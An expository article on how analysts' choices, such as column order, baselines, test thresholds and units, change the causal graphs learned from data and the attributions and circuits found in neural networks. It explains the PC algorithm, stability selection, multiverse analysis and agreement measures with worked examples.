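# Stability of learned causal graphs and neural network attributions when the analyst's choices change

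## Which analysis choices should matter and which should not

Causal structure learning estimates from a table of data which variables cause which others. It produces a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. Interpretability research tries to establish which parts of a neural network's input, or which of its internal parts, produced an output. In both fields, an analyst makes many choices before getting a result, such as the order of the columns, the units of measurement, a reference input, a set of example prompts or a cut-off. Two analysts who choose differently can get different graphs from the same data, or different explanations of the same network. Some of these differences are faults in the method, while others are what a sound method should produce. Telling them apart requires a clear idea of what a causal graph is and what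 an explanation of a network is.

### A causal graph with three variables

An example graph has three variables, X, Y and Z, with direct connections between X and Y and between Y and Z, but not between X and Z. The graph without its arrowheads is called its skeleton, X — Y — Z. Arrowheads can be added to this skeleton in four ways. The correlations below assume linear relations and a correlation of 0.5 between each connected pair.

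| Graph | Name | Correlation of X and Z | The same, holding Y fixed | What responds if someone forces Y to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | chain | 0.25 | 0 | Z |
| X ← Y ← Z | reversed chain | 0.25 | 0 | X |
| X ← Y → Z | fork | 0.25 | 0 | X and Z |
| X → Y ← Z | collider | 0 | −0.33 | neither |

In the chains and the fork, X and Z correlate only through Y, so their correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it vanishes once Y is fixed. Statisticians then call X and Z conditionally independent given Y, meaning that someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X. In the collider, X and Z are unrelated causes of Y and become correlated only among cases with the same Y. Their correlation with Y held fixed is (r_XZ − r_XY · r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XY²)(1 − r_YZ²)) = −0.25 / 0.75, or about −0.33. For example, rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn, so when the lawn is wet, learning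 that no rain fell makes it more likely that the sprinkler ran.

The chain, the reversed chain and the fork therefore imply the same conditional independencies and form a Markov equivalence class. In general, equivalent graphs have the same skeleton and the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two causes are not directly connected (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012, *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*). A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents a whole class in one diagram, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain line where its direction varies. The CPDAG for the chains and the fork is X — Y — Z. The collider is alone in its class, so its CPDAG keeps both arrowheads.

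Anyone who only wants to predict one variable from the others can use any member of the class. Kitson and Constantinou (2022) point out in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* that members generally disagree about the effects of an intervention. The last column of the table shows by how much.

### An attribution, a probe and a circuit

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature or an internal component contributed to an output. Suppose a small network rates loan applications as 2 × income + 1 × savings, so an applicant with income 5 and savings 4 gets 14. One common method multiplies each weight by the difference between the actual input and a reference input, called the baseline. Against a baseline of zero income and zero savings, income scores 10 and savings 4. Against a typical applicant with income 4 and savings 1, income scores 2 and savings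 3, so savings now ranks above income.

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations (the numbers its internal units take while it processes an input) to predict some property, such as whether a film review is favourable. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the network uses that information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works, but nobody uses the ink to navigate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe trained on a version of the language model BERT with random weights. The probe still predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on 300 sentences from film reviews, although the untrained network had learned nothing about sentiment.

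A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly carries out some behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a subgraph of the network's units and connections with at least one path from input to output. The paper's small example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive-or, giving 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A candidate circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. This network has four possible inputs, so a circuit that differs from it on one of them has an error of 0.25.

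In large networks researchers cannot try every subgraph, and they usually score components one at a time by activation patching. A language model reads "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coat to" and favours "Anna" as the next word. The researcher also runs a corrupted prompt in which Anna gives the coat, then repeats the original run with one component's activation copied over from the corrupted one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the component's score, here for a single pair of prompts, as

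S(e, x, x′) = f(x, M_e(x′)) − f(x, M_e(x)),

where x is the original prompt, x′ the corrupted one, M_e the activation of component e, and f the output measure, such as the strength of the preference for "Anna" over "Tom". If patching lowers that preference from 3 to 1, the score is −2. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this number comes from an intervention on the network, though it is always relative to the chosen x′.

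### Sorting the choices

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with ordinary statistics. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort an analyst's decisions by whether the options are equivalent in principle, non-equivalent in principle, or of uncertain equivalence. They worry that if an analyst makes five two-way decisions and one option is better justified in each, only one of the 32 possible analyses uses the better option every time, so an average over all of them means very little. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, likewise separate defensible options from equivalent ones, since two options can both be defensible without being interchangeable.

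Analysts of causal graphs and neural networks can usefully sort their choices by how each should affect the answer. An arbitrary choice should not change the answer, a choice that defines the question may change it, and a sampling choice should change it only within the analyst's stated error.

### Arbitrary choices and the relabelling condition

Column order is the clearest arbitrary choice, and the numbering of classes is another. A requirement for both fits on one line:

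A(πD) = πA(D).

Running a method on relabelled data must give the same result as running it on the original data and then relabelling the result. Swapping the first and third columns is one such relabelling. If the method draws an arrow from rain to wet lawn when rain is in column 1, it must still draw that arrow after the swap moves rain to column 3, even though rain is now variable 3.

*Supervised Whole DAG Causal Discovery* (2020) imposes the condition on a neural network that turns a table of correlations into a causal graph. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (2022) adds the matching rule that the order of the rows should have no effect. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) proves a version for the numbering of classes, using a method that gives each class a randomly drawn code. Because the codes are random, the equality holds for the distribution of predictions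 but not necessarily for every run.

The labels in a result can also be arbitrary. When an algorithm sorts the nodes of a network into groups, it doesn't matter which group is numbered 1. *Optimal Rates for Community Estimation in the Weighted Stochastic Block Model* (2017) therefore requires agreement only after some renumbering of the groups. An analyst who skips the renumbering may find disagreement between two identical groupings.

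*FADO* (2026) proves that the estimate with the smallest expected squared error satisfies the condition if the prior, the assumed distribution over possible causal models, treats all features alike. A method that breaks the condition therefore cannot be the best one under such a prior. The assumption that features are alike fails when the analyst knows that the columns are in time order, because a column's position is then evidence about causation.

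The relabelling condition also explains why column order affects results. Suppose a table has 100 rows and two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. Both are yes in 40 rows, both are no in 40, and each mixed case appears in 10. Swapping the columns gives the same table apart from the order of the rows, so A(πD) = A(D). Together with the relabelling condition, this means A(D) = πA(D), so the resulting graph must stay the same when X and Y trade names. The graph X → Y becomes Y → X under that swap, so a method that returns it has taken the direction from outside the data, most likely from column order. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes the same obstacle for networks. If a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, no preference that respects the symmetry can favour one over the other.

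### Choices that define the question

Both attributions for the loan applicant are correct. One explains why the rating is 14 rather than 0, and the other explains why it is 14 rather than 9, the rating of a typical applicant, so the same feature need not rank first in both. In activation patching, the corrupted input serves as the baseline. Méloux and colleagues got different circuits when they varied the amount of random noise in their corrupted inputs. They treat the amount of noise as part of the experimental question, because small and large deviations may travel through different components.

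*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task as a distribution of queries about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. Once a researcher has fixed all three, finding the best explanation is an objective inference problem. The framework allows researchers to choose a task that favours a particular explanation, but requires them to report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

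In the epidemiological study *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, several analysts worked on one research question and got widely varying results, especially between analyses that followed people over time and those that compared them at one moment. Analyses with similar target quantities and sample sizes agreed more closely. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, warn that analysts may only appear to be answering the same question. In their example, a well-known project on skin tone and red cards in football, vague wording apparently led some analysts to report a simple association and others to make causal claims about racial bias.

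Mahale (2026) treats the corrupted input differently in *Explanation Multiplicity*. He lists it among the defensible settings, along with the discovery objective, the evaluation metric and the size threshold, and counts a changed conclusion as a failure of the evidence. He is considering an audit in which two competent people describe the same system to a regulator. The disagreement comes from how much the claim specifies. "These components matter when the two names trade places" specifies the corruption, so results under another corruption cannot refute it. "The early layers perform the task" has no such condition, so a reader may fairly expect it to hold under any corruption an expert would defend.

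### Sampling choices

The rows that enter a data set and the prompts a researcher draws from a larger pool are matters of chance, so they should affect the answer only as much as the stated error allows. The same is often true of random seeds, depending on what the seed controls. In Mahale's study the seed only selects prompts, so variation across seeds is ordinary sampling variation. But changing a seed that sets a network's initial weights before training produces a different network, and the two networks may really work differently.

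### Units and names

Changing a variable's units affects the results of some methods but not others. In the loan example, an attribution that multiplies weight by distance from the baseline stays the same if the bank records income in units a thousand times smaller, because the weight shrinks by the same factor as the distance grows. An attribution that reports only the weight falls from 2 to 0.002. Some methods for learning causal graphs are also sensitive to each variable's variance, which depends on its units. Kitson and Constantinou cite a 2021 paper by Reisach and colleagues, which showed that the usual way of simulating continuous data makes variance grow from causes to effects and so favours certain algorithms. If an analyst has reason to believe that variance grows this way in the original units, those units are part of the assumptions. Otherwise the units are arbitrary, and switching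 from metres to feet should not change the graph.

Variable names can also affect the result indirectly, through column order. Kitson and Constantinou's data sets list variables alphabetically by default, so renaming "age" as "years" moves its column, and an algorithm that is sensitive to column order may then return a different graph. This differs from a method that uses names as background knowledge, where the name itself provides information about the variable.

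### Non-identifiability and instability

An analyst can tell the chain from the collider by the correlation of X and Z, which is 0.25 under the chain and 0 under the collider. With 20 rows the standard error is about 0.22, so one sample may well point to the chain and the next to the collider. With 2,000 rows it is about 0.02, and samples consistently point to the same graph. The chain and the fork, however, both imply a correlation of 0.25, and both imply 0 once Y is fixed, so more rows of the same kind don't help to distinguish them unless the analyst makes a further assumption.

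Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability from estimator instability for circuits. Non-identifiability means that even infinite data cannot determine a unique answer. Estimator instability is the observed tendency of answers to change when data or settings change, and part of it may come from small samples or improvable approximations. High instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. Stability does not rule out non-identifiability either, because software that always breaks the tie between chain and fork alphabetically will return the same arrows on every new sample.

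More data reduces sampling error, but resolving non-identifiability requires a different kind of evidence or a further assumption. In the three-variable case, one experiment that forces Y to change distinguishes all four graphs. Researchers can intervene on a neural network almost at will, but Méloux and colleagues still found many circuits that perfectly reproduced a small network's behaviour.

In a single published graph, an arrow looks the same whether the data required it, the reverse arrow would have fitted equally well, or one independence test fell just on one side of its threshold. A CPDAG solves part of this problem by using undirected lines where the evidence leaves the direction open, but it is still only one estimate of the equivalence class. Colombo and Maathuis ran the PC algorithm, which starts with every pair connected and deletes connections by testing for conditional independence,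 on yeast gene data under 25 random column orders. Each skeleton had roughly 5,000 connections, of which about 2,000 appeared in no more than half of the orders, and a reader with only one skeleton could not have told which ones they were.

Heat maps, which colour words or pixels by their attribution scores, do not show the baseline, how much the scores would change with other data, or whether a quite different map would fit equally well. When the evidence does not single out one explanation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, together with the uncertainty of the estimate. For the loan applicant, a bank could at least print "compared with a typical applicant" beside the scores of 2 and 3.

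## How to test whether a result survives other choices

To test whether a result depends on an analyst's choices, the analyst repeats the analysis under other reasonable choices and counts how often the conclusion changes. The analyst writes down the claim, lists the choices and the settings an expert could defend for each, and combines those settings. Before running anything, the analyst also chooses a measure of agreement and the threshold that will count as agreement. After the run, the analyst compares the agreement with what chance would produce and looks for the choice that changes the result.

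### From a claim to a grid of analyses

Suppose an analyst has learned a causal graph from a ten-variable health survey, and the graph shows exercise affecting sleep. The claim needs exact wording, because "exercise and sleep are directly connected" can remain true even if the arrow between them reverses. A numerical claim also needs a named quantity. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave all their automated analysts the same target quantity, so that nobody would compare one analyst's odds ratio with another's difference in risk.

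Short and colleagues describe three ways to find defensible settings: a systematic literature review, a panel of experts, or many independent teams that each submit their preferred analysis. All three require judgement, so Short and colleagues advise analysts to document every combination they exclude and why. Two settings can each be defensible but not work together, such as an aggressive rule for removing outliers and a complex model on a small sample. Analysts should also leave out duplicates, because varying a setting that a method doesn't use counts the same analysis several times.

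For the survey, the analyst considers two thresholds for the independence tests, two column orders and two rules for outliers. Crossing them gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications, a specification being one complete set of choices. Invented results might look like this:

| Test threshold | Column order | Outliers kept | Outliers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | as in the file | exercise → sleep | exercise → sleep |
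| 0.01 | reversed | exercise → sleep | exercise → sleep |
| 0.05 | as in the file | exercise → sleep | exercise → sleep |
| 0.05 | reversed | sleep → exercise | sleep → exercise |

An analyst who starts at the top left and changes one choice at a time gets the same arrow in all four analyses, and would report a stable result. The arrow reverses only when the analyst uses the looser threshold and the reversed column order together, and only a crossed grid includes that combination.

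The analyst has to choose the measure and its cut-off before seeing the results, since afterwards it is easy to find a measure that makes them look good. Mahale committed a timestamped plan before his main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that he couldn't present either as a surprise. Preregistering only one of the eight specifications stops the analyst from picking a favourite afterwards, but readers still don't learn what results the other seven would have produced.

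### Measures of agreement

For two causal graphs the usual measure is the structural Hamming distance, the number of pairs of variables whose connection differs:

SHD(G, H) = number of pairs {i, j} for which G_ij ≠ H_ij.

Here G_ij records whether the connection between variables i and j in graph G is absent, undirected, directed from i to j, or directed from j to i. A reversed arrow counts once under this definition, although some software counts it twice, as one deletion and one addition.

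The chain X → Y → Z is at distance 1 from both the fork X ← Y → Z and the collider X → Y ← Z, although observational data can distinguish it only from the collider. If we compare CPDAGs, which each represent a whole equivalence class, the chain is at distance 0 from the fork and 2 from the collider. The distance is also hard to interpret without the size of the graphs. With ten variables there are 45 possible connections, and an empty graph is at distance only 5 from a graph with five arrows, even though it misses all five.

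The Jaccard index suits sets, such as the connections in two circuits:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two sets of ten connections that share five have an index of 5/15 = 0.33. Two sets of k items drawn at random from |E| possible items share about k²/|E| of them, so their expected index is about k / (2|E| − k). For ten connections out of 45, that is 10/80 = 0.125. For circuits of 200 connections in the network that Mahale studied, which has 32,491, it is 0.003, so two circuits can overlap far more than expected by chance and still share few connections. Unequal set sizes lower the index. If one analysis returns 10 connections and another returns the same 10 plus 90 more, the index is 0.1.

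For attributions, readers mostly care about which features come out on top. Top-k agreement is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two rankings have in common, |T_k(a) ∩ T_k(b)| / k, and its chance value is k/n for n features. Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's features as income, savings, debt, age, tenure, and another ranks them as savings, income, debt, tenure, age. Top-1 agreement is 0 and top-2 agreement is 1, which is a good reason to fix k in advance. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole list:

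ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Four features move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, against a chance value of 0. In an image with thousands of pixels, many with scores near zero, the order of unimportant pixels can dominate ρ.

Kendall's W similarly measures agreement among more than two rankings. It equals 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) for m rankings of n items, where S is the sum of squared deviations of the items' rank totals from the average total. Identical rankings give a W of 1. For the two loan rankings, the totals are 3, 3, 6, 9 and 9, so S is 36 and W is 0.9.

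Cohen's kappa corrects agreement on yes-or-no verdicts for the agreement that two unrelated judges would reach anyway:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If two probes each label 90 of 100 film reviews favourable and agree on 82, their raw agreement looks high. But two unrelated probes with the same habits would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the reviews, so kappa is 0. Mahale's circuits had a raw agreement of 60% and a kappa of 0.015, because they were right about equally often but on different prompts.

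The flip rate applies to any claim that an analyst can sort into classes. It is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random from the grid, lead to different conclusions:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of specifications, n the number that lead to a given conclusion, and the sum runs over the conclusions. In the survey, six specifications give one arrow and two the other, so F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 2 × 1)/(8 × 7) = 0.43. For the weaker claim that exercise and sleep are directly connected, F is 0. In a large grid F can't exceed about 1 − 1/c for c possible conclusions, which is 0.5 for two conclusions and 0.89 for nine. A claim with more possible conclusions therefore has more room to flip, and analysts should give c alongside F.

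### Chance baselines

The formulas above cover simple cases. In other cases, the analyst can run the whole procedure on data that contains no real patterns. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, took expression data for 160 genes and shuffled each gene's values separately, so that the correct graph had no connections. The graphical lasso, an algorithm that connects two variables if they remain related when all the others are held fixed, still drew connections, all of which were false.

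A baseline must go through every step that the real result did. If an analyst tries a probe on 30 layers of a network and reports the best score, the baseline must also be the best of 30 scores, which will usually be above the 50% expected from coin flips on one layer.

The random baseline also has to match the real result in size. When Mahale pooled all his specifications, the circuits he had discovered looked less stable than random circuits, but at a fixed size they were more stable. This happened because random circuits of 1,000 or more connections touch every component of the network, so they always lead to the same claim and look perfectly stable even though they contain no information.

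### Resampling the data

A grid of specifications shows how a result depends on the analyst's choices, and the bootstrap shows how it depends on the particular rows in the table. The analyst draws as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, runs the algorithm on them, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the arrow from exercise to sleep appears in 900 of the 1,000 runs, its inclusion frequency is 0.9. This frequency isn't the probability that exercise affects sleep, because a fixed rule for breaking ties can push it to 1 by itself.

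Meinshausen and Bühlmann turned resampling into a selection rule, which they call stability selection. The analyst draws a random half of the rows without replacement, runs the algorithm, repeats this about 100 times, and keeps only the connections whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π. On the shuffled gene data this left few connections or none. They recommend a π between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that results vary little within that range. Under two assumptions, the expected number of false selections V satisfies

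E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p),

where p is the number of candidates and q the average number the algorithm selects from a half-sample. With 45 possible connections, an average of 6 selected and π = 0.9, the bound is 36/(0.8 × 45) = 1 false connection. At π = 0.6 it is 4, so the guarantee depends on the threshold much more than the selected set usually does.

One assumption, a mild one, is that the algorithm does no worse than random guessing. The other is that the false candidates are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint probabilities of selecting them. Causal data often break this assumption. If income affects both diet and exercise, an algorithm is more likely to draw a false connection between diet and exercise than between diet and shoe size. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, but found that the bound held up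 well in their examples with real data. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice.

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues that a noise variable is hard to think of as noise if it correlates so strongly with a real signal that the algorithm selects it more often than average. This defence is reasonable when the goal is prediction, since such a variable does help to predict. It is much less convincing for a causal graph, where the analyst most wants to avoid mistaking a strong correlation for a direct effect.

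Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, drop both assumptions by drawing the half-samples in pairs that share no rows. Their bound holds for any number of pairs, even one, while the original strictly applies only if the analyst runs every possible half-sample. In their example, an algorithm picks 50 of 1,000 variables, so the average selection probability is 5%. Among variables at or below that average, the new procedure with a threshold of 0.6 keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many as the algorithm would pick from a half-sample. The bound limits how many rarely selected variables are kept, so it doesn't cover a false connection that the algorithm selects often.

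*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the same counting to a grid of settings. It prunes one graph of a language model's internal connections under several combinations of thresholds and records the share of combinations in which each connection survives. Parekh states that this share carries no error guarantee, because the grid is fixed in advance and not exchangeable. The subsampling guarantee depends on each run using partly new data. A false connection with a 5% chance of appearing in one half of the rows has only a 0.25% chance of appearing in both of two halves that share no rows. When the settings change but the data stay the same, a chance pattern in the data can produce the same false connection under every setting.

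If settings are nested, so that each stricter threshold keeps a subset of what the looser one keeps, the connections common to all settings are simply those of the strictest one, and the other runs add nothing. Parekh's consensus matched a single setting on all 50 prompts he tried when he used three nested settings, but on only 8 when he used nine settings that combined strict limits on components with loose limits on connections, and the reverse.

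### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Psychologists call the crossed grid a multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a published finding that the effect of fertility on religiosity differs between single women and women in relationships. The original analysis found p = 0.012 in its first sample. Five decisions about preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, could be combined in 120 consistent ways, and only 7 of them gave a p-value below 0.05.

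In the second sample 88 of 210 combinations did, and the result depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". Steegen and colleagues suggest wording that answer more precisely in future surveys, so that analysts don't have to decide how to classify it. A multiverse analysis can thus show where better measurement would settle a disagreement, which an average over the combinations would hide.

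A specification curve, introduced by Simonsohn and colleagues, shows such a grid in one picture. The upper panel plots every estimate in order of size, and the lower panel marks the choices behind each one. Bertran and colleagues drew a curve for the link between watching television news and holding policy views at odds with one's stated ideology. Its estimates run from negative to positive, and its lower panel shows how the analyses differed in choices such as the number of control variables and the regression method. If the marks for one method cluster at one end, the method probably drives the result. When conclusions are categories, such as the direction of an arrow, the analyst can group specifications by conclusion, and the width of each group then shows its share of the grid. Curves become hard to read with thousands of specifications, and Short and colleagues add that they don't easily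 show differences in the order of processing steps.

The specifications are not an independent sample, because they all use the same data and the analyst chose which to include. If the survey's analyst adds a third threshold of 0.001, and all four new specifications give exercise → sleep, the flip rate drops from 0.43 to 0.30 although no data were added. An analyst therefore can't treat 120 specifications as 120 observations and calculate a p-value from the share that agree. For a valid test, the analyst can shuffle the data many times, rerun the entire grid on each shuffled copy, and count how often the resulting curve is as extreme as the real one.

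An analyst can still bootstrap an interval for the flip rate, but should resample specifications rather than pairs of specifications. The survey's eight specifications form 28 pairs, and each specification belongs to seven of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make the interval too narrow. Mahale resamples specifications 10,000 times and notes that the resulting intervals apply only to the grid he chose. The method fails for very small groups because a resample often repeats a specification, and two copies of the same specification always agree. In groups of five, a fifth of the pairs on average consist of two such copies.

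To find out which choice moves the result, the analyst recalculates the flip rate using only pairs that have the same setting for that choice:

F_within = 1 − Σ_g Σ_c n_gc(n_gc − 1) / Σ_g n_g(n_g − 1),

where g runs over the settings, c over the conclusions, and n_gc counts the specifications with setting g and conclusion c. Fixing the threshold in the survey gives 1 − (12 + 4)/(12 + 12) = 0.33, and so does fixing the column order. Fixing both brings the rate to 0. Fixing the outlier rule gives 0.5, slightly more than the original 0.43, because it excludes the pairs that differ only in that rule, and those always agreed. The analyst should report that the arrow's direction depends on column order at a threshold of 0.05. As column order is arbitrary, this is a fault in the method, and choosing the stricter threshold only keeps it out of sight.

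### Splitting the variance of a score

Flip rates suit conclusions that fall into classes. For a numerical score, analysts can use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation comes from the objects being compared, the choice of measurement, and the interaction of the two. Educational testers have the same problem when several examiners mark the same pupils. An examiner who is stricter with everybody leaves the ranking of the pupils unchanged, but one who prefers different pupils from the other examiners changes it.

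Suppose an analyst scores three models with two prompts that should measure the same property:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 84 | 72 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Average | 70 | 80 | 75 |

C ranks first and A last under prompt 1, and the order is reversed under prompt 2, so Kendall's W is 0. The averages still give a clear ranking with C first, and a reader who saw only the last column would have no reason to doubt it.

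The calculation treats each score as the sum of the overall average, a model effect, a prompt effect and an interaction. For example, model A is 3 below the overall average and prompt 1 is 5 below it, so without an interaction A would score 67 on prompt 1. It scores 60, so the interaction is −7. The six interactions are −7, 0 and 7 for prompt 1 and 7, 0 and −7 for prompt 2. Their squares add up to 196, and dividing by (3 − 1)(2 − 1) = 2 degrees of freedom gives an interaction variance σ²_mp of 98.

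The squared deviations of the model averages add up to 18. Doubling this for the two prompts and dividing by 2 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 18. This mean square also includes the interaction variance of 98, so the model variance is σ²_m = (18 − 98)/2 = −40. A variance can't be negative, so analysts set such an estimate to zero. For the prompts, the mean square is 150 and the variance is σ²_p = (150 − 98)/3 = 17.3. Interaction therefore makes up 85% of the total variance, prompt 15% and model none.

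The reliability coefficient for ranking models by their average over k prompts is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp / k).

The coefficient here is 0. With two prompts, the estimated model variance equals the covariance between the two columns of scores, and a complete reversal always makes that covariance negative. If every model had instead scored 10 points higher on prompt 2 than on prompt 1, the interaction would be 0 and the coefficient 1. An analyst who wants to report a model's level as well as its rank must also count the prompt variance as error. The corresponding coefficient, Φ, adds σ²_p / k to the denominator. In the ten-point case, Φ for a single prompt would be 100/(100 + 50) = 0.67.

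Three models and two prompts are far too few for precise estimates. With only one score per cell, the analyst also can't separate the interaction from noise. Scoring several sets of test items under each prompt would separate them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applies this design to probes and warns that when prompts combine two kinds of wording, the analysis must treat each kind as a separate choice.

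The analyst can also use the coefficient to work out how many prompts are needed. If a larger study found a model variance of 49 and an interaction variance of 98, one prompt would give a reliability of 0.33, and the analyst would need eight prompts to reach the conventional 0.8.

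## Variable order when a causal graph is learned from independence tests

In the invented health survey, the arrow between exercise and sleep reversed when the analyst combined a looser test threshold with a different column order. The PC algorithm can behave like this on real data. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published it in 1991, and its name comes from their first names. Several later algorithms use it as their first step, so they are also sensitive to column order. One of them is FCI, which allows for unmeasured common causes.

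### How the PC algorithm works

PC assumes that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the population comes from the structure of the graph and not from, say, two effects that happen to cancel out.

The algorithm first finds the skeleton by connecting every pair of variables and then trying to delete each connection. It tests each pair for independence with nothing held fixed, then tests the pairs still connected while holding one other variable fixed, then two, and so on. It picks the variables to hold fixed only from the current neighbours of one member of the pair (the variables still connected to it), and then from those of the other. When a test finds independence, the algorithm deletes the connection and records the variables it held fixed, called the separating set.

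Conditioning only on neighbours saves many tests, and it is safe as long as every test result is correct. Two variables with no direct connection are independent given the direct causes of one or the other. Correct tests never remove a variable's direct causes from its neighbours, so the algorithm always finds a set that makes the two variables independent.

The second step finds the colliders. For each triple X — Y — Z in which no edge joins X and Z, the algorithm checks whether Y is in the separating set of X and Z. If it isn't, the test found X and Z independent without conditioning on Y, so the algorithm draws X → Y ← Z.

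The third step directs as many of the remaining lines as it can by three rules:

- If X → Y — Z and X and Z are not connected, draw Y → Z, because the opposite arrow would create a collider that the second step didn't find.
- If X → W → Y and X — Y, draw X → Y, because the opposite arrow would create a loop.
- If X — V → Y and X — W → Y, V and W are not connected, and X — Y, draw X → Y, because the opposite arrow would force a new collider or a loop.

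With perfect information about independence, the algorithm returns the CPDAG of the true graph. Column order then affects only the order of the tests.

In practice the information comes from a statistical test. For continuous data most software uses Fisher's z test, which Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe as the fastest in common use. It computes

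√(n − |S| − 3) · |arctanh(r)|,

where n is the number of rows, |S| the number of variables held fixed, and r the correlation that remains between the pair. The algorithm keeps the connection for now if this number exceeds a cut-off, which is 2.58 at a significance level α of 0.01. With 63 rows and nothing held fixed, r must exceed 0.32. At α = 0.05 it need only exceed 0.25. PC therefore treats a failure to detect dependence as independence, and a single such failure is enough to delete a connection.

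### One false result, two skeletons

Colombo and Maathuis use a five-variable example to show how one test error makes the learned graph depend on column order. In the true graph, A and B both cause C, A and C both cause D, and all four cause E. Two of the ten possible connections are absent, because A and B are independent, and B and D are independent given A and C. Suppose the tests detect both independences but also wrongly indicate that C and D are independent given A and E.

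The algorithm deletes A — B at the start and finds nothing more until it holds two variables fixed. What happens then depends on the columns:

| | Columns A, D, B, C, E | Columns A, C, D, B, E |
|---|---|---|
| First deletion | B — D, fixing A and C | C — D, fixing A and E (an error) |
| Neighbours of D afterwards | A, C, E | A, B, E |
| Next | deletes C — D, fixing A and E (an error) | keeps B — D, because C is no longer a neighbour of D |
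| Skeleton | 7 connections, one missing | 8 connections, one missing and one false |

With the second column order, the algorithm never runs the test that would have removed the connection between B and D. It runs that test only if B or D has both A and C as neighbours, but B lost A at the start and D has just lost C. The resulting skeleton has the correct number of connections, so it would not look odd to the analyst.

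### Separating sets and conflicting arrowheads

Column order can also change the arrows when the skeleton stays the same. In another of Colombo and Maathuis's examples, five variables form a ring, A — B — C — D — E — A, whose only collider is E. The tests find all the true independencies, including that of A and C given B, but they also wrongly find A and C independent given D. PC stops at the first separating set it finds. If the column order makes it try D first, it records D as the separating set and, because B is not in that set, draws the false collider A → B ← C. If it tries B first, it correctly draws no collider at B.

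Two colliders can also contradict each other. Suppose the skeleton is A — B — C — D and every separating set is empty. The second step then requires both A → B ← C and B → C ← D, which put opposite arrows on the line between B and C. When Colombo and Maathuis wrote, the R package pcalg overwrote the earlier arrow, so the direction depended on which triple it processed last. The third step can also depend on order. If a line between B and E joins A → B ← C and D → E ← F, the first rule can direct that line either way, depending on which triple it processes first.

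Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025) point out in *How PC-based Methods Err* that a conflict of this kind is valuable information, because it means that no graph of the required type fits all the test results. Overwriting hides the conflict, and some software instead resolves it by ranking the tests by p-value, but this is only a heuristic. When two variables are independent, every p-value is equally likely, so a p-value of 0.9 is no better evidence of independence than one of 0.3.

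Faltenbacher and colleagues propose saving every test result and comparing it with what the finished graph implies. If overwriting produces A → B → C ← D, the graph implies that A and C are dependent, although the test found them independent. They call such a mismatch an incoherence, and prove that settling a conflict always leaves at least one. The check needs no new tests and no knowledge of the true graph.

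### The yeast study

In their yeast study, Colombo and Maathuis ran PC at α = 0.01 on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 cultures, using the original column order and the 25 random orders. Each skeleton had about 1,500 connections that appeared under every order, another 1,500 or so that appeared under at least half of the orders, and the roughly 2,000 unstable connections mentioned earlier.

The arrows were far less stable. An average run drew about 4,800 of them, and only 7 appeared under all 26 orders.

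This was a very hard data set for PC. The genes form 14.4 million pairs, and even if no two genes were related, tests at α = 0.01 would keep about 144,000 connections in the first round by chance. Later rounds remove most false connections, but each wrong deletion changes which tests the algorithm runs next.

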